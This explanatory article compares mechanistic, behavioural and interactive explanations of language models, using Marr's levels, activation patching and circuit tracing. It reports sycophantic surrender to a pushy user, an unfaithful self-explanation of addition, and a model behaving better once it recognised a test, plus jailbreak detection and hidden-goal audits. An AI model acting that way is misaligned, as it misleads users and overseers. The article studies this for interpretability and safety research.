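# Mechanistic, behavioural and interactive explanations of neural networks, and whether they can be reconciled

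## What a level of explanation is, and the three levels at issue

A level of explanation is a choice of what to count as the parts, causes and outcome when explaining a system. Like any complicated system, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can be explained at several levels. Researchers can examine its internal parts, record what it does across thousands of situations, or follow what happens when people use it. It is not obvious how the resulting explanations fit together.

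Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The chatbot correctly replies that it is not, but the user keeps insisting, and at the tenth message the chatbot agrees. Why did the chatbot change its answer?

One answer is that a feature inside the network became active as it processed the tenth message, and tipped the reply towards agreement. A feature is a pattern in the network's activity that corresponds to something a person can name, here perhaps the user's annoyance. Another answer is that the chatbot's developers trained it to please, so it tends to agree with people on all sorts of topics, which researchers call sycophancy. A third is that the user had pressed the point for ten turns in this conversation, and someone who asked once would have got the right answer.

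The explanation that cites the feature is mechanistic, because it describes the network's internal parts, what they do and how they connect. The one that cites a general tendency is behavioural, because it relies on a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. The one that cites the ten turns is interactive, because the causes it describes lie in the exchange between the model and a person, an institution or another model. All three could be true of the same reply.

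### Language models in brief

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). To write a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the network turns input into output, and they normally stay the same while the model answers. Activations are the numbers that the network's parts compute along the way, and they vary with the input. The prompt is the text that the model receives. In a chat it normally contains the conversation so far, so earlier messages can affect later replies.

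Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes training as a process that typically starts from random weights and updates them so that the network predicts tokens better. Developers often add a stage in which people rate the model's outputs, and further updates make the preferred kind of output more common. If raters prefer outputs that agree with them, this stage can teach the model to agree.

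### Explaining, predicting and controlling

Explaining a model's reply means identifying what the reply depended on, well enough to say what it would have been under other conditions. Explanation differs from prediction, which means saying beforehand what the model will do, and from control, which means getting the model to do something else.

People can often predict or control a model's behaviour without being able to explain it. A researcher who has read a thousand such conversations may predict the surrender at turn ten quite reliably without knowing what causes it. An operator may prevent it, also without knowing the cause, by adding a line to the prompt telling the chatbot to hold firm. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) argues that prompting deserves to count as science, and points out that people first unlocked few-shot learning (picking up a task from a few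 examples in the prompt) and chain-of-thought (writing out intermediate steps) by prompting. These techniques gave people a lot of control over models without requiring them to look inside.

Knowing how a system works doesn't guarantee that one can predict its behaviour, either. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) warned that even an AI system's source code or structure can be too little to predict its output well. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar point about language models. Engineers understand the chips, can write down the matrix multiplications and chose the training objective, yet the models still show capabilities that the engineers failed to predict from the objective, the data and the architecture. Whether one kind of explanation is better than another therefore depends on what it is used for. A mechanistic account might be correct in every detail and still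 predict what a chatbot will do less accurately than a crude behavioural rule of thumb.

If asked why it changed its mind, the chatbot will give a fluent reason. This resembles a fourth kind of explanation, but the reason can be plausible without being what the reply depended on.

### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme of levels comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who introduced it using the example of a supermarket cash register (Marr 1982).

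Marr called the top level the computational theory. It covers what the device computes and why. The cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them, and Marr explained why by starting from what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not affect the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying something and returning it should leave a total of zero. Addition is provably the only operation that meets all these conditions.

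The next level down is representation and algorithm. The register needs a way to write numbers and a procedure for combining them, for instance Arabic numerals and the schoolbook method of adding from the right and carrying. Roman numerals would require a different procedure. The lowest level is physical implementation. A child with a pencil may carry out the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors. Marr also gives the example of a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which runs a standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

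Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". The hardware influences which algorithm is sensible, but each level leaves many options open at the others. Some phenomena need an explanation at only one or two levels. For example, the afterimage one sees after staring at a light bulb is explained mostly by the physical mechanism.

The number of levels a system has depends partly on how finely someone divides it, so the well-known count of three is less fundamental than its fame suggests. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, described four levels. Between the algorithm and the basic components, he placed a level of particular mechanisms, such as adders, multipliers and memories that retrieve an item by its address or by its content. The later three-level scheme omits this level.

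*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the three-level version to language models. At the computational level, it starts from the training objective. A system trained to predict likely text should do better when the right answer is itself likely text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. The paper reports tests of this prediction on GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023). When asked to count the letters in a list, the model was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. On a simple cipher, it scored 51% when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Current models may not match these figures, but the result is interesting because the prediction came from the training objective, without examining the model's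 internals.

For the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues borrow from cognitive psychology, which infers hidden procedures from patterns of behaviour. Models that accept images can easily spot a target that differs from everything around it, but they get worse at finding a target that combines two features (such as a red square among red circles and blue squares) as the number of distractors grows. People show the same pattern, and psychologists take it as evidence that the system handles many items in parallel and that items with shared features interfere with one another. In another test, the researchers gave GPT-4 words such as "home", "salary" and "wedding" and had it choose between the names Julia and Ben for each. It often chose Julia for "home" and "wedding" and Ben for "salary". But when asked directly whether women are poor at management, it replied cautiously and warned against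 stereotypes.

Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. They also place methods at this level, such as activation patching, in which a researcher replaces the activations at one place in the network and watches what changes, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can name.

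### Why Marr's levels are not the three at issue

The two schemes cannot be lined up by treating mechanistic explanation as implementation, behavioural explanation as computation, and interaction as a level somewhere above them.

Mechanistic interpretability studies networks from the inside, and researchers differ on which of Marr's levels it belongs to. Ku and colleagues place it at the bottom level, implementation. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who also apply Marr's scheme to neural networks, similarly judge that most past interpretability research concentrated on implementation. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, connects mechanistic interpretability with the algorithmic level.

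Kelly's placement seems more accurate. Marr separated algorithm from implementation because one algorithm can run on different technologies. A language model moved to another make of chip keeps the same features and circuits, apart from small rounding differences. By that test the chip is the implementation, as Keller and Eisenmann also describe it, and it is the best understood part of a language model. The aim of circuit research also supports Kelly's placement. He and colleagues give the example of a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. An algorithmic claim would be that the model first locates the subject, then identifies whether it is singular or plural, then picks the matching verb. An implementation claim would be that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number. Researchers want the procedure, and they study the neurons to find and check it. Angelou's blog post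 *three levels for large language model cognition* cites Marr's complaint that the discovery of a "grandmother neuron", a cell that responds to one familiar person, was a breakthrough but did not explain how or why anyone recognises a face.

However, two networks with different weights might follow the same procedure, and relative to that procedure the weights are an implementation. Circuits would have fit naturally into the mechanisms level that Marr dropped after 1976, which included adders and content-addressed memories. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" for language models, where people have to argue for each boundary they draw. The mechanistic interpretability community also has yet to agree on a formal definition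 of a "mechanistic description", as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that the field's explanations must concern the model, refer to things really present in it, trace causes and be open to refutation.

Behavioural explanation fits Marr's levels no better, because behaviour is evidence for several of them but is not the subject matter of any. He et al. label Marr's top level "computation/behavior" and include among its questions what patterns a system's behaviour shows. But a computational theory in Marr's sense states a system's function and explains why that function suits the task. "This chatbot gives in under pressure" does neither, since it only reports a regularity that might serve a purpose or might be an accident of training. Ku et al. use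 behavioural evidence at both the computational and the algorithmic level.

Marr's levels leave out interaction. In his cash register example, shoppers supply the rules that the register must obey but play no further part. He and colleagues leave out interaction too, although their worked case is deception, which takes two parties. They ask what function deceptive behaviour has, how a model represents the truth and an intention to mislead, and whether particular layers hold those representations. None of these questions concerns the person who believes the lie, except insofar as that person's words are part of the input. They do mention flocking birds, whose rule "steer to the average heading of your neighbors" no one could find by studying a single bird. They give this as a reason to begin with the computational level, but it seems more like a reason to study a larger system, because the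 flock is a group of birds and not the function of any one of them.

### Machine behaviour and the interactive level

The idea of treating interaction as a subject of its own owes much to the programme set out in 2019 by Rahwan and 22 colleagues from computer science, economics, biology, anthropology and other fields. They proposed to study intelligent machines as "a new class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology". They modelled this programme on ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and in particular on the four questions of Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the field.

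Tinbergen's questions concern a behaviour's mechanism, its development in the individual, its function, and its evolutionary history. Mechanism and development explain how an animal comes to act as it does, while function and evolution explain why the behaviour exists. Mechanism and function describe the behaviour at one time, while development and evolution describe a course of events. Rahwan and colleagues use birdsong to argue that these kinds of explanation are compatible. A song can correctly be explained by learning or by the history of the species, but a complete understanding requires both.

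All four questions apply to the agreeable chatbot. The mechanism is what happened in the network as it composed the reply. The development is the training, including the ratings. As for function, Rahwan and colleagues argue that people copy machine behaviours that succeed for the institutions using them, so if users return to chatbots that agree with them, companies have a reason to build more of these chatbots. The behaviour may also have an evolution, because later models can inherit data and rating methods from earlier ones.

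Rahwan and colleagues then ask these questions at three scales, which are the individual machine, the collective of machines, and the "hybrid" system of machines and people. Work on individual machines compares one machine across conditions or several machines in the same condition, which is close to behavioural explanation. The collective scale includes flash crashes, the sudden market collapses that trading algorithms can cause by reacting to one another. The hybrid scale includes questions such as whether news filters shift public opinion. Together, the collective and hybrid scales make up the interactive level. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, a current statement of the programme, gives equal weight to how people perceive machines and how that perception shapes their behaviour, so the human side of the interaction also needs explaining.

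The 2019 examples were mostly trading programs, driverless cars and news feeds. With today's systems, it is harder to say what counts as the individual machine. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools and tracks the state of the task. If the harness behind the chatbot shortened long conversations and dropped the early message with the correct answer, it would be part of the reason the chatbot gave up that answer at turn ten. An explanation that covered only the network would miss this.

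### What the word "level" runs together

Marr's levels are kinds of question about one device. Rahwan and colleagues separate the kind of question from the scale of the system, and any kind can be asked at any scale. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) sorts explanations along two axes, from mechanistic to social and from particular to general, and uses the word "level" for both.

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), separates four axes: level of organization (scale), mode of analysis (method), temporal scope (time span) and scope of generalization (generality). The three answers about the chatbot differ on all four.

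| | The feature was active | The model was trained to please | The user pressed for ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Parts of the network | The whole model | Model and user together |
| Method | Changing activations | Varying prompts, comparing training runs | Varying the conversation |
| Time span | One reply | A training run | Ten messages |
| Generality | This reply, perhaps others like it | Many topics and users | Conversations of this shape |

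Separating level from time span reduces some apparent conflicts between levels. Much of the difference between "a feature was active" and "it was trained to please", for example, is in time span, though they sound like competing explanations. One could also ask a mechanistic question about a long time span, such as how training produced the feature, or a behavioural question about a short one, such as how the chatbot's tendency to agree shifts within a conversation.

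*Position* (2026) argues that a science of AI must study training, and that most mechanistic work remains descriptive because it leaves out this longer time span. It cites researchers who noticed that language models develop internal structures for syntax suddenly during training. They then changed when these structures emerged and confirmed that their emergence caused a later jump in grammatical ability. The paper also gives a less successful example, selectivity, which is the tendency of some units in a network to respond to one kind of input. Selectivity looked like a clue to how trained models work but turned out to be a leftover from early training. The observation was accurate, but researchers could not have learned what it meant by studying only the finished network.

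The three levels at issue are defined on different axes. "Mechanistic" refers to both a scale and a method, "behavioural" mainly to a method and a degree of generality, and "interactive" to a scale. A researcher can look for a mechanism at the interactive scale, such as exactly how insistence builds up over ten turns, or study an internal part by its behaviour. Many explanations will therefore belong to more than one level, and an argument over which level is the right one may have no answer.

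### Four senses of "reconciled"

To ask whether the three kinds of explanation can be reconciled is to ask at least four different questions.

The weakest demand on explanations at different levels is that they be consistent. Marr gives the example of a gas in a bottle. Scientists describe its temperature and pressure without writing an equation for each particle, and try to show that this description is, in principle, consistent with a description of the particles. Consistency is worth having, but it is easy to achieve when two explanations share no terms. For example, a claim about a feature and a claim about ten turns of insistence can hardly contradict each other until someone specifies how insistence affects the feature.

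Derivation is a much stronger requirement. It means deducing the higher-level explanation from the lower-level one, which philosophers call reduction. Anyone with the weights can run the model on the ten messages and get the reply, but this doesn't derive the interactive claim, which covers other users, other wordings and other falsehoods. A derivation would also need some account of how people press a point, which the weights don't contain. Marr required less than this. He wanted levels of description "linked, at least in principle, into a cohesive whole", and accepted that working out the links in full might be impractical.

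Findings at one level can also rule out explanations at another. He and colleagues call these "mutual constraints". An account of the task narrows the search for algorithms, and knowledge of the physical system limits which algorithms it could be running. If the feature that makes the chatbot give in responds to the user's annoyance and ignores evidence, then it is doubtful that the user persuaded it with good arguments. Conversely, if the chatbot gives in about geography but never about arithmetic, a feature that fires on annoyance regardless of topic cannot be the whole explanation.

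Some authors think behavioural findings should constrain mechanistic explanations more than the reverse. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) holds that explaining how or why a model produces its outputs is difficult without a good description of what it does, because researchers would not know where in the network to look. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, go further. They consider the methods that match internal features to beliefs or intentions too fragile to rely on alone, and want severe behavioural tests across many contexts as the foundation.

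The last sense is a division of labour, in which each kind of explanation answers its own question, as with Tinbergen and the birdsong. "Why did the chatbot agree?" looks like several questions once one spells out the contrast. The chatbot agreed at the tenth message, after refusing at the first, because it was pressed. It gave in when another chatbot, given the same ten messages, did not, because it has a disposition that the other lacks. If the question is why this network produced a yes given exactly these words, the answer has to come from the activations.

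Dividing the questions among the levels of explanation is attractive because it lets everyone be right, but for the same reason it can hide real disagreement. Suppose a researcher suppresses the annoyance feature and the user presses on for ten turns as before. If the feature account is correct and complete, the chatbot should no longer give in. If it still does, either the feature never mattered or another part of the network can produce the same effect. In both cases the original mechanistic explanation is wrong or incomplete, however the questions are divided.

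## Mechanistic explanation: from internal parts to behaviour

A feature that is active whenever a chatbot gives in to an insistent user may not be the reason it gives in. The feature could instead track something that tends to accompany long arguments, such as short, irritable messages, and have no effect on the reply. To find out, researchers change the feature and check whether the reply changes too. Deliberately changing one variable to see what else changes is called an intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods up to mid-2026, makes interventions part of its definition of mechanistic analysis. Under this definition, an analysis is mechanistic only if it deals with a network's internals and supports claims about cause and effect.

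Mechanistic explanation usually starts with a behaviour narrow enough to measure, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers then split the network into candidate parts, find the parts that matter for the behaviour, work out what each does, and test the resulting account with further interventions. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next, since an experiment can locate a part that matters without showing what it does.

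### Splitting the network into parts

The most obvious parts of a language model are the ones its engineers designed. Most current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Attention layers, made up of attention heads, move information from one token's position to another's. They alternate with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), layers of artificial neurons that process the information at each position separately.

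Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they make poor parts for mechanistic analysis. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them. A concept then corresponds to a pattern across neurons, so researchers look for these patterns, called features, instead of labelling individual neurons.

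A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such patterns. It takes the activations x at one place in the model and approximates them as a weighted sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, and each a measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training reduces both the approximation error and the number of patterns in use, so nearly all the a's are zero for any one token. The autoencoder learns the patterns without a list of concepts to find. Researchers label the patterns afterwards, mostly by reading the texts on which each one is most active, and the labels are guesses until someone tests them.

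### Activation patching

The standard way to find out which parts of a model matter is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the model gets the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it gets "The Colosseum is in", which should produce "Rome". In the patched run, it gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activations of one part, such as an attention head, with those saved from the clean run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that part carries information the answer depends on.

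Measuring the movement requires a score. A common choice uses logits, the numbers that the network assigns to the possible next tokens just before it converts them to probabilities. The score here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and the patching effect is

(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

This equals 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so replacing this one part closes three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Repeating the experiment for every head and layer shows where the relevant information is.

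The map depends on the score. Ignoring all tokens except the two cities, the logit differences above correspond to a probability for "Paris" of 98% in the clean run, 12% in the corrupted run and 92% in the patched run. Put those into the same formula and the effect is 0.93 instead of 0.75. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because probabilities can hide parts that work against the right answer. (If "Paris" is already very improbable, a part that makes it even less probable hardly moves the number.)

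Which parts activation patching finds also depends on the pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the second prompt is the same sentence in Italian, patching finds the parts that track the language. If it is "The Louvre is in", patching finds the parts that deal with the landmark. If one prompt should be completed with the city and the other with the country, patching finds the parts that determine which fact the model recalls. Patching doesn't find parts that do the same job for both prompts, even if they are essential.

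The way a prompt is corrupted can also affect the result. In 2022, Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that encode the subject's name, and concluded that language models recall facts mainly in their early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL. They found a clear peak around layer 16 when they added noise, but it largely disappeared when they swapped the subject for another one instead. Across their variants, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the network into states it doesn't reach in normal use.

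Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to explain why the two tests can give different results. If the output requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only A does not bring it back, because B is still corrupted. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only A does not break it, because B is still intact.

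Real networks contain backups of this kind. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the small version of GPT-2 predicts "Mary", and researchers have found attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they disable one of these heads, others that normally contribute little start copying the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups compensate for about 70% of what a disabled part contributed. A researcher who only disabled the part would then see about 30% of its contribution. A similar backup could keep a chatbot giving in after someone suppresses the feature responsible.

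### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025 go through all the steps for a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. One of these behaviours is completing "36+59=" with "95" in a single step.

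Ameisen and colleagues identified the parts with a cross-layer transcoder. It is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate how the MLP layers turn their input into their output, rather than to rebuild the activations at one place. Theirs had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one and to the answer. They held the attention patterns fixed at their original values, so the contributions to a feature add up. The result is an attribution graph, a wiring diagram for one answer. An automatic procedure removed the weak connections, and the researchers then grouped similar features by hand.

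Addition is unusual because one can try every case. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature that responds to the total appears as a diagonal stripe, and one that responds to last digits appears as a grid. Within this small domain, the plots describe the features exactly. They revealed many mistakes in the labels the researchers had based on ordinary text. For example, the researchers had labelled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as one for sums ending in 5.

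The graph for 36+59 contains parallel paths. In the path for rough size, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the path for last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for answers ending in 5. A third path has intermediate precision. The paths combine late in the network to give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

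The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues argue that the network needs such entries. A feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each of the two numbers, and the feature becomes active if that sum exceeds a threshold. If a feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, which each make 5, the four contributions together exceed twice the threshold. The same four contributions also make up 1+3 and 2+4, so at least one of those pairs must exceed the threshold too, although neither makes 5. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so the network needs an intermediate step, which the table entries provide.

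To test the account, the researchers returned to the original model, set groups of features to the negative of their normal values, and recorded the effects on the other groups and on the answer. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did the opposite. With the "ends in 6" feature suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9.

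After Claude answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues also asked it how it got there. Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The attribution graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, with no sign of carrying. The better evidence against the schoolbook method is that the rough-size features persisted when the last-digit path was disrupted. In the schoolbook method the tens depend on the carry, so disrupting the last digits should disrupt the tens as well. The answer 98 alone would not rule out carrying, since 9+9 also carries a 1.

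Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add through a separate process. If so, the model's explanation accurately reflects how people describe addition.

### What the account predicts

A mechanistic account most directly predicts the effects of interventions. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence that the graph assigns to one feature over another with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Across pairs of features, the rankings by these two measures had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later, because errors accumulate. In the addition case, if suppressing "ends in 6" makes the model behave as though it were adding 9 and 9, then suppressing "ends in 9" should produce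 the last digit of 6+6 and the answer 92. The model answered 91, so the account correctly predicted which digit would change but not its new value.

An account can also predict which other inputs use the same path, and the addition study did this very well. The table entry for 6 and 9 was active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a list of astronomical measurements in which a period began at minute 6 and lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so it should end at minute 45. Another was an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who had only watched the model do sums would have little reason to connect them with citations.

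Mechanistic explanations can also predict failures. If the model combines a rough size with an exact last digit, its wrong answers should often have the right last digit and be ten too high or too low, whereas someone who forgets to carry always ends up ten too low. A list of the model's wrong answers would be enough to check this. A more consequential failure is inventing facts. The researchers found features in Haiku that make it say it can't answer, and these are active unless features for a familiar name or question suppress them. This suggests the model is most likely to make something up when a name is familiar but the facts about it are not.

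### How much the tracing leaves out

The addition study is a success that its researchers chose to present. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even for those prompts they explained only a small fraction of the mechanism.

Several different measures describe how much remains unexplained. The transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, so by that measure about a fifth of the MLP layers' output was not captured by features. The researchers included this part in the graphs as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but which nobody can interpret. When they replaced all the MLP layers of a smaller, 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases, excluding tokens that were easy to predict. In a graph from that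 model that the paper offers as representative, features and input tokens accounted for about 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by importance, and error nodes accounted for the rest.

The errors are spread unevenly. When someone used scrambled letters to ask for malware and Haiku refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. That is unfortunate, because people would most like an explanation when the input is strange.

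Another gap is that the method takes attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. For example, Haiku picks option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces this choice to a feature that is active just after the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the main thing to explain.

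Many of the features are also narrower than the concepts people want to use. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Finally, a graph explains only one token. Barez and colleagues note that this is true of most current circuit methods, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. A chatbot changing its mind over ten messages is an example.

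### The negative results for sparse autoencoders

All of this depends on whether the features are the right parts. In the month the Anthropic papers came out, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published reasons to doubt that they are. They reasoned that sparse autoencoders should help with some practical task if they really find the concepts a model uses. The task they chose was detecting, from a model's activations, whether a user wants something harmful.

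The researchers compared this kind of detector with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which overall direction in the activations goes with harmful requests. They trained both kinds on about 4,000 prompts for Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards, and others were innocent requests about harmful-looking text, such as counting its words. The researchers then tested the detectors on different datasets with new jailbreaks.

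The linear probe was nearly perfect, including on the new material. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features fit the training data and handled fresh examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the autoencoder loses some of the relevant information.

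Smith and colleagues left two explanations open. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder may be working as intended and the probe is picking up a mixture of many concepts. Or the model may have the concept, but the autoencoder fails to learn it. They reduced their work on sparse autoencoders but did not abandon it, partly because the features had helped them notice flaws in their data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could also achieve similar results on that kind of task.

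Researchers don't know the true features of real models, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of these features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. The results may not carry over to language models, but they show that an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well using the wrong features. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence for an explanation. A result like the change from 1995 to 1998 is much better evidence because it tests what a particular feature does.

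Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the good and bad results are compatible. The failures mostly come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want, and a probe can learn it from examples. Autoencoders do better at finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. This fits the addition study quite well, since few people would have collected labelled examples of "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" from citations.

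### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

By the end of 2025, the same DeepMind team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, as it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for a goal nobody can yet measure directly. The team was disappointed by progress towards full reverse-engineering, including its own. Autoencoders still left large errors that showed no sign of going away, and backup parts made interventions hard to interpret. The behaviours of most interest also now involved long chains of reasoning and models that use tools over many steps.

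The main example, which Nanda (2025) also used in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, largely because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best pattern came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and autoencoder features did no better.

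This result was useful and required little understanding of how the model recognises a test. In a 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a defender of the older programme grants that the pragmatic approach is appealing but calls it "quietly broken". The post describes pure mechanistic work as a slow bet that understanding networks will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. If that is right, a test chosen in advance is a poor way to judge the work. The discovery that Haiku reuses its addition table for journal volumes, for example, would have earned no credit on any safety task. Lindsey and colleagues similarly compare their method to a microscope, which is valuable for the discoveries it makes possible.

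Google DeepMind answers that a proxy task can itself be about understanding. In one exercise, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Google DeepMind also concedes in the essay that complete reverse-engineering might work with enough time, and calls it "one bet among several".

The negative results support the pragmatists' point that researchers spent years improving reconstruction scores without learning much about what their tools could do. They don't show that full understanding is out of reach. A partial account may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, but deriving a model's general dispositions from its parts would require something much closer to the ambitious programme's goal of full understanding.

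### Judging mechanistic claims

Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often report the examples on which a method works, leave out simple baselines, and give more credit to explanations that people can follow than to explanations that match the network. They propose judging every mechanistic claim on five dimensions. The addition study does better on some than on others:

| Dimension | What it asks | The addition study |
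|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores given to parts match the effects of changing those parts? | Fairly well: a correlation of 0.72 across pairs of features in general |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Partly: 21.7% reconstruction error, and no account of attention |
| Stability | Do other wordings, settings or random seeds give the same account? | The same kinds of features appear in the bare sum and in a conversation |
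| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Suppressing one path mostly spares the other; Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether their simplified diagrams suffice |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or repair what the model does? | Exact plots for addition; many wrong labels when the researchers used ordinary text |

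Under causal validity, the survey defines necessity as the share of performance lost when researchers disable a circuit, and sufficiency as the share that remains when they disable everything else. Suppose a model gets 90 sums out of 100 right. If it gets 45 right with the circuit disabled, necessity is 1 − 45/90 = 0.5. If it gets 72 right with only the circuit working, sufficiency is 72/90 = 0.8. The circuit alone preserves most of the performance, but the other parts preserve half of it without the circuit, so the network has some redundancy. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. Other circuits may also fit the evidence.

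The survey also compares mechanistic evidence with behavioural evidence, which comes from inputs and outputs alone. Behavioural tests are fast and cheap, and they work on any model that answers questions. But test questions can leak into the training data, and a model may detect that it is being tested and act differently. Two models can also give identical answers by different methods, one robust and the other a shortcut that will fail in new conditions.

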